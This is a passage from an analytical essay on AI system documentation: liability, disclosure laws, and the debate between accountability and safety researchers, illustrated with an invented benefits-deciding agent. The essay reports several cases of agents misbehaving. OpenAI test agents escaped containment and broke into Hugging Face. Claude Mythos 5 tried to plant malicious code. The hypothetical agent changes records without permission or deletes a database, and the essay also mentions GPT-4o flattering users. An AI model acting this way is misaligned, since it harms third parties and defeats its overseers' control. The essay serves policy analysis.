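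A subpoena lets the FTC compare what a company published with what its staff wrote to each other, which no reader of a system card can do. It doesn't mean that either company broke the law. California says its own subpoenas were less successful. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were pressing OpenAI for more information about the July attack.

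### What three laws require developers to document

Lawsuits and subpoenas mostly uncover documents after something has gone wrong. Three recent laws require frontier developers to write some of them beforehand.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must write | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Technical documentation, a summary of training data and, for models posing "systemic risk", safety evaluations and incident reports | Mostly the EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model; the public gets the training data summary |
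| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The public gets the framework and model reports; the state's emergency services office gets the rest |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports, among other disclosures | The public gets the framework; a new state office gets the incident reports |

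The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report resembles a safety case more than most system cards do, but outsiders may get only a summary.

The California and New York laws focus on very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fraud software could wrongly stop payments to thousands of people and still cause harm far below these thresholds.

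Even the July attack fell outside California's reporting rules. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". KQED reports that the attack didn't qualify because it injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion may be narrower, since it covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the attack, the public would not have received the report. California sued under general nuisance and unfair competition laws that long predate SB 53.

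An affected person can use a developer's published documents as evidence in a case under some other law, but none of the three laws lets that person sue for damages because the developer failed to produce a document. In California and New York, only the attorney general can seek penalties. In the EU, a person can complain to a national authority, but the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The rights to an explanation and to contest an individual decision come from separate rules, which mostly bind the organization using the system.

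The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, gives Europeans a stronger tool. It treats software as a product and lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers damaged property, lost data, and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It doesn't cover people whose only loss is a wrongly stopped benefit payment.

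SB 53 does help outsiders in one way, by requiring large developers to follow the safety framework they publish and forbidding misleading statements about whether they do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" level of cyber risk, but that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project could make this accusation only because the framework was public, and SB 53 didn't allow the group itself to sue.

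### Whether liability makes developers less candid

That ambiguity protected OpenAI. A company that breaks its promise is easier to catch if it wrote "we will not release a model above this score without these three safeguards" than if it wrote "we will apply appropriate safeguards." Similarly, a developer that estimates a 5% chance of escape gives a future opponent much more to use than one that calls the risk "low", because the estimate supplies *P*, the probability of harm in Learned Hand's formula.

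Admissions made after a problem carry the same danger. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had been too ready to flatter and agree with users. PPC Land reports that Florida quoted the acknowledgment when it sued the company in June 2026. A company lawyer who reads that complaint will probably advise engineers to write less next time. Gebru and colleagues foresaw this problem for datasheets, and some of the civil society experts in the Microsoft interviews thought lawyers were already causing the gaps in published documents.

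But a developer that says nothing about a danger also risks a claim for failure to warn, like the one in the Lines case. The safest course for a lawyer is therefore to warn about every danger in general terms and avoid specific commitments, which would mean more of the general disclaimers that Chae and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

There is little direct evidence of how much liability has changed what AI developers write. OpenAI published its card for the child abuse classifier on the day California sued, with several other lawsuits already pending, and still included the poor results for Black children. But one card can't show what the company left out of others. There is some better evidence from medicine. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation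 of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere, but admitting errors evidently didn't cause a large increase in lawsuits. However, the hospitals offered money along with the admissions, which AI developers have rarely done.

Mandatory disclosure would reduce the penalty for being the only candid company. If every developer had to publish, in the same format, how often its agents escape during testing, a company with 80 incidents would be easier to compare with its competitors, and OpenAI would have less reason to feel singled out. Rules work well for figures like this, which an inspector can check, but less well for judgments. A law that requires a developer to discuss the risk of sabotage can't easily make the discussion frank.

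For judgments, protected reporting may be better. In American aviation, pilots and others can send accounts of their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish people based on these accounts, unless the accounts describe accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore report near misses that forecasters need and nobody would otherwise hear about. SB 53 offers some similar protection by exempting incident reports to the state from public records requests and shielding certain employees who report dangers. But it requires reports of so few incidents that the protection covers little.

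Making everything a developer reports secret and inadmissible in court would hurt the people who need evidence. Hugging Face would be able to learn less about why OpenAI's agents had attacked it, and a developer might report an embarrassing fact mainly to keep it out of a lawsuit. Aviation has a partial solution to this problem too. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, US law keeps its conclusions about the probable cause out of civil lawsuits, but the parties can use the facts its investigators collected.

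A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's own analysis of an incident and its estimates of what might happen next, while still allowing logs, test results and incident counts to be used in court. It should not protect public assurances, because customers rely on them. California could still cite the 80 losses of control and OpenAI's claims about its monitoring. It might lose access to a frank internal memo predicting the attack, which would be the best possible evidence of foreseeability. That loss would matter, but without some protection OpenAI's staff may be reluctant to write such memos.

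## Do the two traditions disagree about facts or about purpose?

In June 2022, a conference in Seoul on fairness, accountability and transparency published both "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" and "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models". "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", by Raji and colleagues at universities and the ACLU, begins with people like Brian Russell, who went bankrupt after Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged him for unemployment benefit fraud. His was one of more than 20,000 such cases, and the state took two years to clear him. "Predictability and Surprise", by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, is about models whose creators may not know most of what the models can do.

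Raji and colleagues called it "extremely premature" to worry about an agent so intelligent that people lose control of it. They argued that AI has to work at all before it can be dangerous because it works too well. Ganguli and colleagues worried about abilities that nobody had looked for. To illustrate this, they asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend. The models weren't built for this task, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it.

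The two papers are partly compatible, since a model can surprise its developer both by failing at something easy and by succeeding at something dangerous. But they suggest different answers to three factual questions: whether deployed systems work, whether severe novel behavior is a realistic risk, and whether tests predict what happens in use.

### Whether systems work

The best AI systems have improved a lot. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Professionals had already completed the projects, and half had taken them more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's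 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

An agent at that level still falls short on nearly three in five projects. The index also excludes projects that require dealing with people, which an agent deciding benefit claims would have to do constantly.

Results on easy tasks are similarly mixed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A public agency should care more about the lower figure, because two people with nearly identical claims ought to get the same answer.

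It isn't an error rate for benefit claims, though. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it is harder than a random set of easy questions. Pictures also caused 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that reads photographed receipts may do worse than one that reads typed forms.

The claim that AI systems often don't work therefore poorly describes the best general-purpose models in late 2026, although they are still unreliable. It may remain accurate for the systems many agencies use. Raji and colleagues noted that public agencies often rely on simple models made of handwritten rules, which neither benchmark tested.

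Part of this dispute is about purpose rather than facts. Raji and colleagues mention an automated welfare system in Indiana that led to a 54% increase in denied applications. An official trying to cut spending and a family that needs the money could both accept that figure and still disagree about whether the system worked.

### What became of the 2022 dismissal

The events of July 2026 count heavily against "extremely premature". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project. Raji and colleagues were discussing something more extreme, an agent too intelligent for anyone to control. That hasn't happened, and we can still only forecast whether people could lose control permanently. But severe behavior that a developer failed to anticipate through testing has now occurred, and a document meant to predict behavior has to cover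 it.

Raji and colleagues' reasoning has held up less well than their forecast. They argued that fears about AI alignment assume an industry that can make systems carry out any clearly stated objective. The July agents were dangerous without meeting that condition, because they were skilled enough at hacking to reach other people's computers and OpenAI could not reliably keep them within the limits of the test. If METR is right that an impossible task led the agents to start communicating, the loss of control began with the kind of ordinary failure that Raji and colleagues wanted people to take seriously.

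The word "premature" also involves a judgment about preparation. Four years passed between the conference and the attack. Starting in 2022 would have been early if good containment takes six months to build, and late if it takes ten years. Evidence can settle how long the work takes, but not how much to spend on it while people like Russell are waiting for the state to clear them.

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe disagreement about how likely uncontrollable agents are as arguably one of the root differences between the two camps. They trace several other disputes to it, including those over urgency, funding, regulation and whether people who warn about such agents are sincere. If they are right, the incidents of 2026 should have reduced some of those disputes too, but it is too early to know because the large surveys of the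 research literature end in 2025.

### Whether tests forecast use

The two traditions are closest on what it takes for a safety claim to deserve belief. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analyzed 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, fields that roughly match the accountability and safety traditions. They looked closely at the 163 papers that seriously engaged with the other field or combined the concerns of both. In each field, about three-quarters of these papers discussed this question.

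Researchers in both traditions make similar complaints about measurement. One group of ethics researchers found that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. Two safety researchers found that a probe meant to detect whether a model "believes" a sentence might only be detecting a word like "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a joint account of what evaluations can establish as the largest opportunity for cooperation.

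Neither side has much reason to dispute the evidence from work such as OpenAI's replay of real conversations. A claimant's adviser and a safety researcher could both accept that tests predict common behavior roughly and new kinds of behavior poorly.

### Differences that evidence can't settle

Other differences concern what a document is for.

| Question | Documentation for contestability | Documentation for prediction |
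|---|---|---|
| Who reads it? | The affected person, her adviser, a journalist or a court | Whoever decides whether to release, buy or restrict the system |
| When does it matter most? | After a decision or a harm | Before the system meets new conditions |
| What counts as success? | A wrong decision is reversed, or a right one properly explained | The forecast turns out to be accurate |
| Whose harm comes first? | Often that of people who are already badly off | Often that of the largest number of people |

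The two traditions differ less than they appear to in the table. Raji and colleagues, for instance, wanted developers to assess a product's limits before release, and many safety researchers study incidents after they happen.

The last row comes from Bristow and colleagues. They associate safety research mainly with utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, and ethics research with equality or with giving priority to people who carry the heaviest burdens.

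Suppose an agency can afford to fix only one of two flaws in its software. The first wrongly stops payments to 80 of the agency's poorest claimants every year. The second has a 1% chance each year of corrupting the records and stopping payments to all 80,000 claimants for a month. The expected number of people affected each year is 80 for the first flaw and 800 for the second, so an official who counts everyone equally would probably fix the second. An official who accepts the same numbers but gives extra weight to the poorest might fix the first, especially if those 80 people would lose their homes.

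Bristow and colleagues warn that these are stereotypes. Many researchers fit neither camp, and views also differ on matters such as open-source models and the concentration of power in AI companies.

### Two documents about one benefits agent

To separate purpose from fact, take an AI agent that decides housing benefit claims. It reads the evidence, writes to people for missing papers, and approves or refuses each claim. A refused claimant's adviser and the minister who may extend the agent to the whole country agree on all of these invented facts:

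- In a one-year pilot, the agent decided 100,000 claims, of which 80,000 were valid. It wrongly refused 2,400 of the valid claims, or 3%.
- It wrongly refused 9% of the 10,000 valid claims with handwritten evidence, and about 2% of the rest.
- Handwritten evidence is twice as common nationally as in the pilot region.
- The agent has no permission to change claimants' records, but it did so three times when the agency replayed 30,000 old claims in a simulation.
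- Nobody has tested the agent during a change in the benefit rules.

The adviser would want her client to receive something like this. Bold type marks what also appears in the minister's document.

> **Version 2.1 of the agent** refused your claim on March 3 because it read the rent in your landlord's letter as $150 a month. We have enclosed a copy of the letter and a log of everything the agent did with your file. **The agent wrongly refused 3% of valid claims in the pilot, and 9% of those with handwritten evidence**, like yours. **It is not allowed to change records, but has done so in tests.** If the rent is wrong, you have until April 2 to call Maria Lopez, who can reverse the decision. Your existing payments will continue until she has reviewed it.

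The minister would want something more like this:

> Version 2.1 of the agent wrongly refused 3% of valid claims in the pilot, and 9% of those with handwritten evidence. Nationally, the agency expects the agent to wrongly refuse about 3.9% of valid claims, or 31,000 of 800,000 a year. The agent is not allowed to change records but has done so in tests, at a rate probably between 2 and 29 changes per 100,000 claims. The agency has no basis for forecasting what the agent will do when the benefit rules change. The agency will suspend the agent if it wrongly refuses more than 5% of valid claims in any month.

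Both documents give the agent's version, its error rates and the limit on what it may do. The rest of their content differs because their readers need different information, even though those readers agree on everything. The minister doesn't need the landlord's letter, and the national forecast won't help the claimant show that her rent is $1,500.

This result follows partly from the setup, which gives the two readers different jobs. Still, it shows that readers can want different documents without disagreeing about the system. They also aren't necessarily in conflict, since the agency could write both documents if it had the staff.

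### The same purpose with different facts

Suppose both readers want only a forecast to inform the national decision. Suppose also that the agent refused 20% of valid claims in the pilot, turning away 16,000 people, and never exceeded its authority. Both would put the refusals on the first page and need only one sentence about unauthorized actions.

In another version, the system wrongly refused only 0.1%, or 80 people, but it deleted a database containing everyone's records once in the 30,000 replayed claims. At that rate, the agency should expect about three deletions in every 100,000 claims. Readers from both traditions would want that on the first page.

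The facts would also change a document written only for contestability. If the agent sometimes deletes records, a refused claimant needs to know whether it deleted hers, because missing records may be why it refused her.

Much of the 2022 disagreement was of this kind. Raji and colleagues were thinking of systems like MIDAS, Ganguli and colleagues of large models with undiscovered abilities, and each paper gave reasonable advice for the systems it described. As agencies start using general-purpose agents for jobs like MIDAS's, one system can have both kinds of problem, so researchers have less reason to argue over which kind deserves attention. Documentation for contestability will still need to name an official, and documentation for prediction will still need to include a margin of error.

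### Who writes, who checks and who can compel disclosure

All of this assumes that the readers agree on the facts, but the agency or its vendor produces nearly all of them. The adviser may not believe the 3% figure, so the dispute may really be about trust and power.

Appeals against Idaho's Medicaid formula are good evidence for this view. The people who reviewed them said it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the formula's results, according to a source that Raji and colleagues quote. Better documentation would not have given those reviewers the authority to overrule the formula.

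Safety documents also raise suspicions. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of human extinction can benefit AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It may also lead to rules that burden smaller competitors, and it draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. A reader who accepts this argument could see a system card's long chapter on catastrophic risk as a kind of advertising. But a warning that benefits a company can still be true, and it can also hurt the company, as OpenAI found when California used OpenAI's own warnings against it.

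Distrust of developers, however, doesn't clearly separate the two traditions. Bristow and colleagues list it as common ground, since both camps think technology companies usually don't take ethics and responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same rules. Among papers that tried to bridge the fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of 38 safety papers discussed public oversight with real powers, compared with 1 of 21 ethics papers. The numbers are small, but they give no reason to think that safety researchers simply trust companies.

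The bigger difference is in how much access insiders and outsiders have. OpenAI's researchers can replay private conversations that independent researchers never see. A claimant's adviser has even less access, and may need a court order to see a formula.

An inspector who could demand every record would let both readers of the benefits documents believe the 3% figure, but would not make the two documents more alike. Trust and power therefore explain a lot about why people reject the documents they get, but less about why they ask for different ones.

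### Two research communities

The distance between the research communities may make the disagreement look deeper than it is. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers published at 12 conferences since 2020 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships linked only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random.

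Some of their other results are less dramatic than they sound. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

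Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers they studied as "disengagement". They describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their method also counts any paper that never mentions the other field. That would usually include a paper on making image classifiers robust, which most people would call specialization. A language model classified the papers. Its agreement with the researchers was modest at first, and improved after they reread the disputed cases along with the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgments.

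Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 32 papers, 26 of them from ethics, in a category called "radical confrontation", meaning active efforts to discredit the other side. They cite Raji and colleagues' argument about loss of control as an example. The label seems harsh for a short passage in a paper about faulty products, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also say that confrontation can be productive.

Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the fields separate. Critics of safety research say it diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming to preventing unlikely catastrophes. Critics of ethics research say that engineers can't build anything from a demand for justice. The first argument is partly factual, and Bristow and colleagues recommend testing whether the two causes compete for resources. Documentation partly answers the second, because a requirement to report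 the false positive rate for each group is a demand for fairness that engineers can act on.

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to merge their efforts. They propose shared benchmarks that would, for example, require a model to both resist manipulation and treat groups equally. Such benchmarks could be valuable because one safeguard can undermine another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups. If a filter made the benefits agent harder to manipulate but also made it refuse more immigrants, separate safety and fairness reports might not show that the filter caused the extra refusals.

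Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also present a case for keeping the communities distinct, without fully endorsing it. Separate groups can pursue independent lines of research that a forced synthesis would dilute. The history of documentation gives this some support. The ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition without asking permission, and a group that relied on Amazon for access to its models might have hesitated to do the same. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore focus on shared problems and leave open whether the communities should unite. They also ask for a vocabulary that separates empirical disputes from conflicts of values, so that cooperation doesn't create a false consensus.

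### Where the purposes need each other and where they compete

A challenge is stronger when the developer or agency has said specifically what to expect. If the benefits agency publishes only that its agent "may make mistakes", it can dismiss 6,400 wrong refusals as the mistakes it warned about. If it has forecast that the agent will wrongly refuse no more than 4% of 80,000 valid claims, or 3,200, the claimants' lawyers can show that the agent wrongly refused twice as many as the forecast allowed.

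A forecast, in turn, depends on a record of failures. Suppose only 240 of the 2,400 people wrongly refused in the pilot win an appeal. If the agency counts only successful appeals as errors, it will estimate an error rate of 0.3% when the true rate is 3%, and a national forecast based on that estimate will be far too low. Making appeals easier would help wrongly refused claimants and improve the forecast. The agency could also check a random sample of decisions, which would catch errors affecting people who never appeal.

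The two traditions are harder to reconcile on secrecy. Test questions lose their value if developers train models on them, so Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and Kelly and colleagues publish only about a fifth of their questions. This keeps the scores useful for prediction, but an outsider who doubts a score can't check most of the test behind it. The benefits agency has a similar reason to hide its tests for fraud, but an honest claimant may need to see the test she failed. A court or inspector could examine the secret material for her, as European law allows for disputed trade secrets, but she would then have to trust their reading of it.

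Length is easier to deal with, because the agency can publish a one-page version for claimants alongside the full document, though this takes more work.

The two traditions conflict most directly over staff time. Suppose the agency has 2,000 hours a year for checking its agent, and reviewing a refused claim takes two hours. It could review 1,000 refusals, but each 500-hour simulation of the national rollout would mean 250 fewer reviews. If 40% of reviews end in a reversal, each simulation would leave 100 people without money they are owed. The simulation might reveal a fault that would otherwise affect thousands, or it might reveal nothing.

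Better evidence about how often simulations find faults would help the agency choose, but the agency would still have to weigh helping a hundred people now against possibly protecting a larger number later. Bristow and colleagues suggest assigning different concerns to different teams within an institution. That would stop urgent appeals and forecasting from using up each other's time, but someone would still have to decide how many hours each team gets.
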